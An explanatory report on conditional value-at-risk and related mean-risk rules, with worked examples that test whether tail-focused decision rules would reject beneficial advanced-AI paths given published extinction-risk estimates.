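# Weighing the Benefits of Advanced AI Against Its Worst Outcomes: Tail Measures and Mean-Risk Objectives

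## What does conditional value-at-risk measure, and what does it leave out?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) scores a choice with uncertain results by its average result in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where investors and insurers use it to account for rare large losses. AI researchers have since adopted it for systems in which a rare failure could do great harm.

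Developing advanced AI could bring cures, wealth and scientific knowledge, but it also carries some chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction. Someone who judges it by the average over all possible results will accept a small chance of disaster if the benefits are large enough, while someone who averages only the worst results may refuse however large the benefits are. No rule is generally agreed on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved which decision-making approaches can support trade-offs in decisions such as deploying a frontier system, when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

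An *outcome distribution* is the set of possible results of a choice with their probabilities. Larger numbers mean better results here. The *expected value*, or mean, is the average of the results, weighted by probability. A *quantile* marks a position in the ranking from worst to best. The 5% quantile is the lowest value for which the chance of doing no better is at least 5%. The *tail level*, written α, is the share of probability that counts as the worst cases. It is commonly 1% or 5%, and the examples here use 5%. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within that worst α share, and the *upside* is the value of everything above it.

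Value-at-risk (VaR), the older measure from which CVaR takes its name, is the α quantile itself, stated as a loss. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, while CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, is the average loss in those cases. They find it strange that people in finance more often ask about the smallest loss than the average.

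### A worked example

Suppose a government could back a path of AI development with five possible outcomes. The numbers are invented, and zero stands for the world as it is now.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Value × probability | Part inside the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | −100 | 1% | −1.0 | 1% |
| Serious harm, later repaired | −20 | 3% | −0.6 | 3% |
| Disruption with little gain | −5 | 16% | −0.8 | 1% |
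| Solid benefits | 10 | 60% | 6.0 | none |
| Transformative benefits | 50 | 20% | 10.0 | none |

The fourth column adds up to the mean, 13.6. CVaR averages only the worst 5% of the probability distribution. The catastrophe accounts for 1%, the serious harm for 3%, and the last 1% comes from the 16% for disruption. The sum is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.03 × (−20) + 0.01 × (−5) = −1.65, and dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of −33.

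Splitting the third outcome matters because an average of every outcome at or below the 5% quantile, which is −5, would take in 20% of the probability and come out at −12. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to distributions with discrete outcomes like these. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) works through several cases in which the cutoff falls inside a single outcome.

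Multiplying the best outcome by 1,000, so that transformative benefits are worth 50,000 instead of 50, raises the mean from 13.6 to 10,003.6. CVaR stays at −33 because it depends only on the worst 5% of outcomes, which haven't changed. It would still be −33 if the factor were a million.

Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If the catastrophe were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the 5% quantile would still be −5, so VaR would not change, but CVaR would fall from −33 to −213.

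CVaR is a plain average of the outcomes in the tail, so it also cannot distinguish a tail that is bad throughout from one that is mostly harmless with a small chance of something far worse. At the 5% level, a 5% chance of −33 has a CVaR of −33, and so does a 1% chance of −165 if every other outcome in the tail is zero. Anyone who thinks that extinction differs in kind from a severe but survivable loss has to build that difference into the values assigned to outcomes. Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza (2007), in *Conditional value at risk and related linear programming models for portfolio optimization*, call a single CVaR "in some manner crude" for this reason, and they combine several tail levels so that more extreme events can get more weight.

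### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR has a second definition, which looks less natural and turns out to be more useful. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave it for losses. For outcomes it reads:

CVaR = the maximum over t of { t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / α }

X is the uncertain outcome and t is a threshold, which can be any number. The shortfall, max(t − X, 0), is how far the outcome falls below t, or zero if it doesn't. E[…] averages the shortfall over the whole distribution. Dividing by α turns this into an average over the tail, so a small α gives shortfalls a lot of weight. Subtracting the result from t gives a candidate score, and CVaR is the highest score across all values of t.

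In the example, when t = −20, only the catastrophe falls short of t. It does so by 80 with probability 1%, so the average shortfall is 0.8. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16, so the candidate is −20 − 16 = −36. When t = −5, the catastrophe adds 0.95 to the average shortfall and the serious harm adds 0.45, for a total of 1.4, and the candidate is −5 − 28 = −33. When t = 10, the candidate is −78. The highest of these is −33, as before.

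The candidate peaks at the 5% quantile because raising t by one point adds one point to the candidate and subtracts the probability of an outcome below t, divided by α. Between −20 and −5 that probability is 4%, so each added point subtracts 0.8 and the candidate rises. Just above −5 the probability is 20%, so each added point subtracts 4 and the candidate falls.

With this formula, a computer can search for the best choice and the best t together, without first finding the quantile. When there is a finite list of possible scenarios, as in much of finance, the search can reduce to linear programming, one of the easiest kinds of optimization. The formula also shows why the upside drops out. If t is −5, outcomes of 10, 50 and 50,000 all have a shortfall of zero.

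The tail level α sets how much of the distribution CVaR averages, starting from the worst outcomes. At α = 100%, CVaR includes every outcome and equals the mean, 13.6. It falls to 4.5 at 80%, −12 at 20% and −33 at 5%. At 1% it reaches the worst case, −100, and stays there for every smaller α because the catastrophe fills the whole tail. Widening the tail a little from there does not bring the benefits back into the score. In this example, the best outcome has no effect until α exceeds 80%.

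### Losses and outcomes

The sign of CVaR varies between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev measure losses, so larger values are worse, the tail is on the right, and the aim is to make CVaR small. They also name the level by the share of cases outside the tail, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so their "95% CVaR" is a CVaR at α = 5% here. At that level, they define CVaR as the minimum, over all thresholds, of the threshold plus 1/0.05 times the average excess loss. In the example, the minimizing threshold is a loss of 5 and the scaled excess is 28, so CVaR is a loss of 33.

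Mansini and colleagues measure outcomes, as this report does, so they would get −33 and try to make it as large as possible. Acerbi and Tasche also use the distribution of outcomes but put a minus sign in front of the result, so they would report +33. Choices rank the same under all of these conventions. The meaning of α also varies between papers, and Sarykalin and colleagues use it for the 95% rather than the 5%. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, mean shortfall or tail VaR.

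### From Markowitz to CVaR

Weighing a mean against a measure of risk goes back at least to the economist Harry Markowitz. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) rejected the rule that an investor should simply maximize expected return. That rule puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and it never prefers a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one, although diversification is "both observed and sensible". Markowitz proposed considering both the mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A portfolio is efficient if no other has a higher mean without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean. An investor can calculate which portfolios are efficient but still has to choose among them. In *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz*, Markowitz credited Bruno de Finetti with having essentially proposed the same analysis for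 reinsurance in 1940.

Variance counts good surprises as risk, which is awkward for a technology with a large upside. If the best outcome in the example were multiplied by 1,000, the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would rise from about 22 to about 20,000. By that measure the path would be far more dangerous, even though nobody would be worse off in any outcome. CVaR averages only the worst outcomes, so it does not show more risk when the best outcome improves.

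By the 1990s banks had settled on VaR, which measures only the bad side but has a different flaw. The VaR of two projects together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, two independent AI deployments might each have a 4% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss. At the 5% level each has a VaR of zero. If both run, the chance of losing at least 100 is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. CVaR is 80 for each and about 103 for the pair, and in general the CVaR of a combination never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. Acerbi and Tasche consider this property, called sub-additivity, so basic that they decline to call VaR a risk measure at all.

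CVaR joined variance and VaR as a risk measure around 2000, but it did not displace them. In 2006 variance was still the most widely used risk measure in portfolio selection, and VaR in regulation and reporting, according to Roman, Mitra and Darby-Dowman in *Mean-Risk Models Using Two Risk Measures*. Rockafellar and Uryasev circulated their paper on CVaR in September 1999 and published it in the *Journal of Risk* as *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). Ogryczak and Ruszczyński independently derived the same formula in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, starting from the theory of which gambles every risk-averse person would prefer. Researchers used CVaR together with the mean from the start. Rockafellar and Uryasev minimize CVaR among portfolios that meet a required expected return, while Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, in *Portfolio optimization with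 conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002), maximize expected return subject to limits on CVaR. Roman and colleagues also describe a single objective that trades mean against risk at a set rate, which amounts to a mean-CVaR score when CVaR is the risk term. Ranking choices by CVaR alone therefore departs from how finance has mostly used the measure.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that minimizing CVaR and minimizing variance give the same portfolio when losses follow a normal distribution and the return requirement binds. The choice of risk measure matters when the distribution is lopsided, and a distribution that combines a small chance of extinction with a large chance of great benefit is very lopsided.

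### Why tail measures appeal for catastrophe

The usual argument for tail measures is that averages can hide rare but severe harms. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that developers typically train AI systems for average performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events. An assistant that is almost always safe would still be a catastrophe if it once recommended an action that led to needless large-scale harm. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument about chatbots, whose output is mostly normal and harmful only in the tail. For AI catastrophe, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) draws on risk modeling for heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare extreme events make up most of the total risk.

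The mean already counts the catastrophe. In the example, it deducts one point, which is 1% of 100. People who favor tail measures want a larger deduction. CVaR deducts 20 points for the same catastrophe, because dividing by 0.05 multiplies everything in the tail by twenty. Whether a bad outcome deserves more weight than its probability gives it is a question about values that can't be settled mathematically.

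Unlike a rule based only on the worst case, CVaR also reflects how likely that case is. Suppose safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and the other 0.9 percentage points shift to outcomes with solid benefits. The worst case is still −100, so the work makes no difference under a worst-case rule, but CVaR improves from −33 to −15.9.

But the score then depends on the part of the distribution that people know least about. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the events that determine CVaR are the ones that occur least often in the data. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and error, extrapolates from less extreme losses to the far tail. This is reasonable when moderate losses are plentiful and resemble the large ones,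 but it is much harder to defend for human extinction, which has never happened and may not look like a bigger version of any smaller accident. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can do worse than VaR on new data when the model of the tail is wrong.

Expected value has the same problem. In a lecture on extinction risk that the Australian Treasury (2026) published, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh said that unknown probabilities make the expected-value framework harder to apply, but that giving up cost–benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. Switching to CVaR does not solve the problem and may make it worse. If the true chance of catastrophe in the example were 2% rather than 1%, with the extra percentage point taken from the chance of solid benefits, the mean would fall by 1.1, from 13.6 to 12.5, while CVaR would fall by 19,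 from −33 to −52.

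## Would a rule that looks only at the tail reject every beneficial AI path?

A *pure tail rule*, which ranks choices by CVaR alone, does not always reject every beneficial AI path. It rejects every path with any risk of catastrophe only if it ignores benefits when it averages the worst 5% of outcomes. If it averages net outcomes, the worst 5% can include good results, which can outweigh a small chance of disaster. Once the chance of disaster reaches 5%, no benefit is large enough to outweigh it.

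In a model with two outcomes, an AI path leads to a catastrophe worth −L with probability p, and otherwise to a benefit worth B. The *baseline* is going without advanced AI, which is worth 0 for certain. The model leaves out the risks that real baselines carry.

Slides from the NBER, the US National Bureau of Economic Research, set out models of AI by the economist Charles Jones that have a similar structure. The world either suffers an existential catastrophe or doesn't, and the decision-maker maximizes expected utility. In the two-outcome model, an expected-value rule accepts the AI path when the expected benefit, (1 − p)B, is greater than the expected loss, pL, so B/L has to exceed p/(1 − p). The benefit must therefore be more than about 0.02 times the loss if the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and about 0.11 times the loss if the chance is 10%.

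### Counting only the harms

The strictest tail rule replaces every gain with zero and then takes CVaR. The worst 5% of outcomes (α = 0.05) then contains the catastrophe and, if p is below α, some zeros. The score is −pL/α when p is below α, and −L otherwise. If L is 100 and the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the score is −0.2. The baseline scores 0, so the rule rejects the AI path. A smaller p brings the score closer to zero, but it stays negative for any p above zero. The benefit B does not appear in the formula, so even a cure for every disease would not change the result.

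In *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage*, Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić (2015) call this measure Expected Tail Loss. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) points out that the same step turns any risk measure into one that counts only harms.

Critics of precaution often have a rule like this in mind. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a regulator with a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem that would harm millions. Maximin, which compares only worst cases, has to reject the drug, and so does the harms-only rule. Phillips-Robins concludes that this can't be right, because absolute safety is impossible.

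This result is not specific to CVaR. In *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions*, Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari (2014) studied tests a regulator could use to decide whether a bank or insurer has enough capital. They looked for tests that ignore the size of gains, depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, and are *coherent*, which means roughly that mixing or scaling up acceptable positions always gives another acceptable position. Under a technical condition, only one test meets all three requirements, and an institution passes it only if its chance of default is zero.

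Anyone who wants to ignore gains and still accept some risk therefore has to give something up. They could tolerate a fixed amount of harm. If the harms-only score may fall to −5 and L is 100, the rule accepts up to a 0.25% chance of catastrophe. Scaling up an acceptable project can then make it unacceptable, which seems reasonable for a dangerous technology. They could instead use a test based on VaR, but VaR ignores how bad the tail is, so the test would accept a 4% chance of extinction.

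Gao and Munari (2017), in *Surplus-invariant risk measures*, argue that ignoring gains makes sense when the gains and losses fall on different people. An insurance company's shareholders keep any surplus, but its policyholders bear the shortfall if it fails. A regulator who protects policyholders has no reason to accept a greater risk of failure because the shareholders might earn more. But when a test is meant to weigh risk against return, Gao and Munari consider ignoring gains "clearly off the target".

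Whether a harms-only test suits AI depends on whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits. If a company's investors collect most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger, the test suits a regulator who acts for the public. It suits a government much less well if the benefits are cures and higher incomes for the same people who bear the risk.

Some safety standards also define risk by harm alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts ISO 31000, a general standard in which risk includes opportunities, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Defining risk this way doesn't require rejecting everything, because safety-critical industries accept some risk above zero. US aviation, for example, accepts a probability of up to one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent safe flight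 and landing.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that an AI system is safe, notes that in a safety-critical risk assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. If L really is infinite, a harms-only rule rejects every path that carries the risk, but so does expected value, since no finite benefit can make up for an infinite loss. The problem then comes from the value placed on extinction, so changing the decision rule won't solve it. Phillips-Robins finds an infinite value implausible, because people willingly accept some risk of death in exchange for other things.

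### Averaging net outcomes

CVaR in its usual form keeps the gains. In the two-outcome model, the catastrophe takes up p of the tail. If p is less than α, successes fill the remaining α − p, because there is nothing else to fill it with. The score is therefore

CVaR = [−pL + (α − p)B] / α when p is below α, and

CVaR = −L when p is α or more.

The AI path beats the baseline when (α − p)B is greater than pL. Rearranging gives p < αB/(B + L), or equivalently B/L > p/(α − p).

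With a 2% chance of catastrophe, two-fifths of the tail is catastrophe and three-fifths is success, so the rule accepts the path if B is more than two-thirds of L. If L and B are both 100, for example, CVaR is +20. With a 10% chance, catastrophe fills the whole tail and CVaR is −L for any B.

Koch-Medina and colleagues (2014) derive the same formula, with the sign reversed, for a financial position that either loses or gains a fixed amount. A large enough gain makes the position acceptable when the chance of loss is below the tail level, but the position is never acceptable if the gain is zero.

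The table shows how large the benefit has to be, as a multiple of the loss.

| Chance of catastrophe | CVaR at the 5% level | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 4% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 4.9% | 49 | 0.05 |
| 10% | never accepted | 0.11 |
| 90% | never accepted | 9 |

In this model, CVaR equals the expected value with the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 20 and capped at 100%. A 2% chance counts as 40%, a 4% chance as 80%, and a 5% chance as certainty. This is why the required benefit climbs steeply just below 5%.

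For the heart drug, the rule is fairly easy to satisfy. It treats a 0.001% chance of harm as 0.02%, so the regulator can approve the drug if its benefit is worth more than about one five-thousandth of the possible harm. A drug that saved 5,000 lives but had that chance of harming 5 million people would pass, even if each harm counted as much as a death.

The tail level α also limits how much catastrophe risk any benefit can justify, so whoever sets it for AI decides how large a chance of extinction could ever be acceptable. At α = 1%, no benefit can justify a 2% risk. At α = 20%, the rule accepts a 10% risk if B is larger than L.

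This limit matters most for risks that build up. In one of the Jones models in the NBER slides, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−δT), where T is how intensively people use AI and δ sets how quickly the risk grows. Consumption also grows with T. If T counts years and δ is 1%, the chance of catastrophe passes 5% after a little over five years. From then on, the tail rule rejects any further use of AI, however fast the economy grows, while a maximizer of expected utility would still weigh the extra growth against the extra risk.

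The two-outcome model makes the rule seem more favorable to AI than it is, because it assumes that avoiding catastrophe always yields the full benefit. In reality, some successes are disappointing, and these enter the tail before the larger benefits do. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, a 10% chance that AI disappoints and yields only 1, and an 88% chance of a large benefit. The worst 5% then contains the catastrophe and part of the disappointing outcome, so CVaR is (−2 + 0.03)/0.05 = −39.4, whether the large benefit is worth 100 or a million.

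More generally, the rule rejects any path that has at least a 5% chance of ending below the baseline, because the tail then contains only losses. That is why no increase in the benefits could have made the rule accept the earlier path with five outcomes, which had a 20% chance of some net harm. Advanced AI plausibly has at least a 5% chance of leaving the world slightly worse off, which would be enough for the rule to reject it.

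Some researchers have the opposite worry, that CVaR is too lenient because it counts gains at all. In the two-outcome model with a 2% chance of losing 100, raising B from 60 to 70 moves CVaR from −4 to +2, although the catastrophe remains as likely and as bad. Koch-Medina and colleagues object that such a test lets a gain for a company's owners compensate for a loss to the people it owes money. *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall* (Koch-Medina and Munari, 2016) concludes that rules based on CVaR do not necessarily protect those people much better than rules based on VaR.

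### Using CVaR as a limit

CVaR can also serve as a pass-or-fail test. A *tail limit* allows any path whose CVaR is at or above a set level, and another criterion, usually the mean, is used to choose among them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly distinguishes criteria for accepting a risk from criteria for choosing among options.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses limits on the probability of death in this way. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three regions. In the top region, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", apart from exceptional cases. For members of the public, that region begins at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. In the middle region, people may accept a risk for its benefits if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, below about one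 in a million per year, HSE usually asks for no further action unless a reasonable precaution is available. HSE adds that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and because public concern often decides first whether a risk is acceptable.

A fixed limit can still reflect benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes using a threshold from defining it. Regulators may set benefits aside when they check an activity against the threshold, but they should always consider them when they choose it, and greater benefits can justify a looser threshold.

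The next table applies the rules to four invented options. The catastrophe is worth −100 in each case, and the tail limit requires a CVaR of at least zero.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit otherwise | Harms-only CVaR | CVaR of net outcomes | Tail limit | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advanced AI | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 30 | −2 | 27.4 | passes | 29.9 |
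| Ambitious | 1% | 50 | −20 | 20 | passes | 48.5 |
| Headlong | 10% | 1,000 | −100 | −100 | fails | 890 |

Under the harms-only rule, the best option is no advanced AI. Ranking by the CVaR of net outcomes puts the cautious path first. The first three options meet the tail limit, and the ambitious path has the highest mean among them. Ranking by expected value alone puts the headlong path first, even with its one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

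A harms-only rule that tolerates no harm would reject every beneficial AI path, and so would maximin. The CVaR of net outcomes would not, since it ranks two of the three AI paths above the baseline. The effect of a tail limit depends on where it is set. A limit of zero excludes only the headlong path here, while a limit of −100 would allow all four options. It would even allow a path on which catastrophe was certain, because CVaR can't fall below the value of the worst outcome.

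### Saturation

CVaR *saturates* once the worst outcome fills the whole tail, meaning that it stops responding to that outcome's probability. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with four equally likely losses and a tail that covers the worst one-eighth of cases. The largest loss has a probability of one-quarter, twice the size of the tail, so CVaR equals that loss.

At the 5% level, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance therefore get the same score. Suppose L is 100 and B is 50. Safety work that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 10% raises the mean by 120 points but leaves CVaR at −100. Once the chance is below 5%, each percentage point removed adds 30 points to CVaR. A developer who followed the rule would have no reason to do the first and most valuable part of the work unless it expected to get the chance below 5% eventually.

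Saturation can also reverse a sensible ranking. A 90% chance of an outcome worth −99 scores −99, while a 10% chance of an outcome worth −100 scores −100. The rule ranks the 90% chance higher because it compares only how bad the two catastrophes are.

A defender of the rule can reply that both paths are unacceptable, so their order doesn't matter. This reply works as long as a safe alternative exists. If every available option has at least a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, the rule ranks them all equally. Phillips-Robins makes a similar complaint about maximin, using pandemics as an example. No policy rules out the worst case completely, so maximin can't identify the best one. CVaR has this problem only when the chance of catastrophe is at least α.

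Saturation also makes the verdict sensitive to small differences in an estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% can accept the path if the benefit is more than four times the loss. Someone who puts it at 5% must reject the path however large the benefit, as must someone who puts it at 60%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that estimates of AI risk come mostly from modeling and expert judgment, and few such estimates could reliably distinguish 4% from 5%.

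### Same tail, different benefits

CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes, so a pure tail rule also ranks two paths equally if they differ only in their upside. Suppose the earlier path, with a 2% chance of −100 and a 10% chance of 1, has two versions, one where the remaining 88% is worth 10 and another where it is worth 10,000. The means are 6.9 and about 8,798, but CVaR is −39.4 for both.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński offer a way to picture this by plotting a curve of the running total of value times probability, from the worst outcomes to the best. CVaR at the 5% level is the height of the curve at 5%, divided by 0.05. At 100%, the height is the mean. The curves for the two versions are identical through the worst 12% of the distribution, and after that the curve for the better version is higher.

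They also prove that when one choice's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the first choice has *second-order stochastic dominance* over the second. Everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk would then rank the first at least as high as the second. CVaR never ranks a dominated choice above the one that dominates it, but it can give both the same score, as it does here.

Breaking ties by the higher mean would settle this case, but only because the tails match exactly. If the catastrophe in the better version were worth −100.1 instead of −100, its CVaR would be −39.44, and the rule would choose the other version. That choice would give up 9,990 points in 88% of cases to avoid losing an extra 0.1 points in 2%.

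## Does refusing advanced AI have a tail of its own?

A world without advanced AI could still end in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so refusing AI has a tail of its own. The two-outcome model left this out by treating the baseline as perfectly safe. Once the baseline carries some risk, a pure tail rule may require less benefit from AI, require none, or rank the two options equally. The result depends on how the two risks compare with each other and with the tail level.

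### Adding risk to the baseline

Suppose that without AI, a catastrophe worth −L happens with probability r, and otherwise the world stays as it is, which is worth 0. With AI, the catastrophe happens with probability p, and otherwise the benefit is B, as before. But p now covers every cause of the catastrophe, including AI itself and whatever other dangers remain.

When r is below the tail level α, the worst 5% of baseline outcomes contains the catastrophe and some zeros, so the baseline's CVaR is −rL/α. The AI path's CVaR is still [−pL + (α − p)B]/α when p is below α. AI therefore scores higher when (α − p)B − pL is greater than −rL, which rearranges to

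B/L > (p − r)/(α − p).

If the chance of catastrophe is 2% with AI (p) and 1% without it (r), the benefit (B) has to exceed 0.33 times the loss (L), down from 0.67 times when there is no chance of catastrophe without AI. The expected-value condition becomes B/L > (p − r)/(1 − p), so the same change lowers the ratio it requires from about 0.02 to about 0.01.

A risky baseline matters less as p approaches 5%, because the denominator depends on p but not r. At p = 4.9%, a 1% baseline risk lowers the required benefit from 49 times the loss to 39 times, which is still very large.

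If AI lowers the total risk, p is smaller than r and the right-hand side is negative, so AI scores higher even if its only benefit is the added safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons if its goals matched human ones. If the other dangers come to 3% and such an AI would cut them to 1%, AI lowers the total risk as long as it adds less than about two percentage points of its own.

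The formula applies only when both risks are below α. The full set of cases at the 5% level is:

| | Baseline risk r below 5% | Baseline risk r at least 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-path risk p below 5% | AI wins if B/L > (p − r)/(α − p) | AI wins whatever the benefit |
| AI-path risk p at least 5% | AI loses whatever the benefit | Tie |

The tie comes from saturation, and here neither option is safe. If the risk is 6% without AI and 60% with it, the rule gives no reason to refuse AI.

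### What published estimates imply

The philosopher Toby Ord published widely cited risk estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports his total as a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. It also reports that in March 2026 the average estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 points.

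A simple way to estimate r is to subtract AI's share from the total. Ord's figures then give p = 16.7% and r = 6.7%, and the Metaculus figures give p = 5% and r = 2%. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* breaks down older Metaculus-based forecasts from June 2022 by cause. Its rows add up to 1.87% for near-extinction, including 1.56 points from AI, and 9.69% for a broader category of catastrophe, including 3.06 points from AI.

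The next table shows how large the benefit has to be, as a multiple of the loss, for AI to beat the baseline under a pure tail rule.

| Estimate | p | r | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, 2020 | 16.7% | 6.7% | tie | never accepted | 3 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 5% | 2% | never accepted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Metaculus, June 2022, near-extinction | 1.87% | 0.31% | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
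| Metaculus, June 2022, catastrophe | 9.69% | 6.63% | tie | 9.9 | 0.3 |

On Ord's figures, the 5% rule rates a one-in-six chance of catastrophe the same as a one-in-fifteen chance. Widening the tail to 10% makes the rule reject AI outright, and at 20% it accepts AI if the benefit is more than three times the loss. Any of these verdicts would be hard to defend to someone deciding whether to build AI.

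The total risk in the March 2026 Metaculus figures is exactly 5%, the rule's cutoff, so the rule rejects AI however large the benefit. If the total were 4% and AI still contributed 3 points, the rule would accept AI for a benefit of more than three times the loss. Metaculus forecasts differ by more than that one point. The forecast for a question opened there by the user jzima (2017) is a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. If AI again accounted for three-fifths of the risk, the required benefit would be only 0.15 times the loss. Part of the gap between the forecasts is presumably due to "near-extinction", which the 5% figure includes.

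There are also general reasons to distrust such numbers. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* finds none of the aggregate forecasts of existential risk reliable, partly because nobody knows whether people who forecast well over a few years can do so over many decades. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that Metaculus is probably too optimistic about extinction, since forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not be alive to lose points.

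Ord's figures also cover more than extinction. According to MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, they are estimates of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, which includes a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, so the risk from AI alone could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

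Most of Ord's baseline comes from dangers that nobody can describe well. He put the risk at 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios. Together they make up 5.3 of the 6.7 percentage points. If the true figure for unforeseen dangers were a third of his estimate, r would fall to about 4.4%, and the 5% rule would favor rejecting AI instead of giving a tie.

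### Why subtraction is crude

Subtracting AI's share is correct only if refusing AI would remove that share and leave every other risk unchanged. The other risks could rise or fall.

Refusing AI could lower some of the other risks, because AI contributes to them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord points out that language models could help people engineer and release dangerous pathogens, so refusing AI would reduce the pandemic risk. MichaelA finds it unclear whether Ord's "unaligned AI" category includes deliberate misuse, or AI systems that destabilize nuclear strategy as a side effect. If the category excludes these, the 10 points leave out some of the danger that AI causes.

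Other risks could also rise if the world refused AI. A forecast of total risk describes the world people expect, in which AI probably arrives and may protect against other threats. A world that refused AI would lose that protection. Stopping AI could also create new dangers. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire, including secret or military development and an enforcement system that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. Both the lost protection and these new dangers should be counted in r.

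Subtracting AI's 10% from Ord's 16.7% total also creates a smaller arithmetical problem. Extinction can happen only once, so the total doesn't count the other dangers in cases where AI causes extinction first. If the risks were independent, the baseline would be 7.4% rather than 6.7%.

The time horizon can matter more than any of this. Growiec and Prettner note that even a small constant risk of extinction each year makes extinction certain eventually. If Ord's 6.7% is spread evenly over a century, the cumulative risk passes 5% after about 74 years. Suppose launching AI carries a one-off 4% risk and AI then removes the other dangers. Over 50 years the baseline risk is about 3.4%, so AI needs a benefit of 0.6 times the loss. Over 200 years the baseline risk is about 13%, and launching AI is better whatever the benefit. If AI did not remove the other dangers, the total risk with AI would also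 pass 5%, and the two options would tie.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom bases his argument on the point that "the baseline is not safe". He compares developing AI to risky surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Without surgery, a patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. In Bostrom's analogy, the disease is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

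The simplest of his models compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and a constant rate that low gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

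(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be one-third.

Waiting may also be better than either extreme. In the next model, safety research reduces the risk while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the risk is still about 32%. If a safe alternative were available, a pure tail rule that counted only extinction would delay launch by at least 45 years, until the risk fell below 5%. By then, about two-thirds of the people now alive would be dead at the model's death rate.

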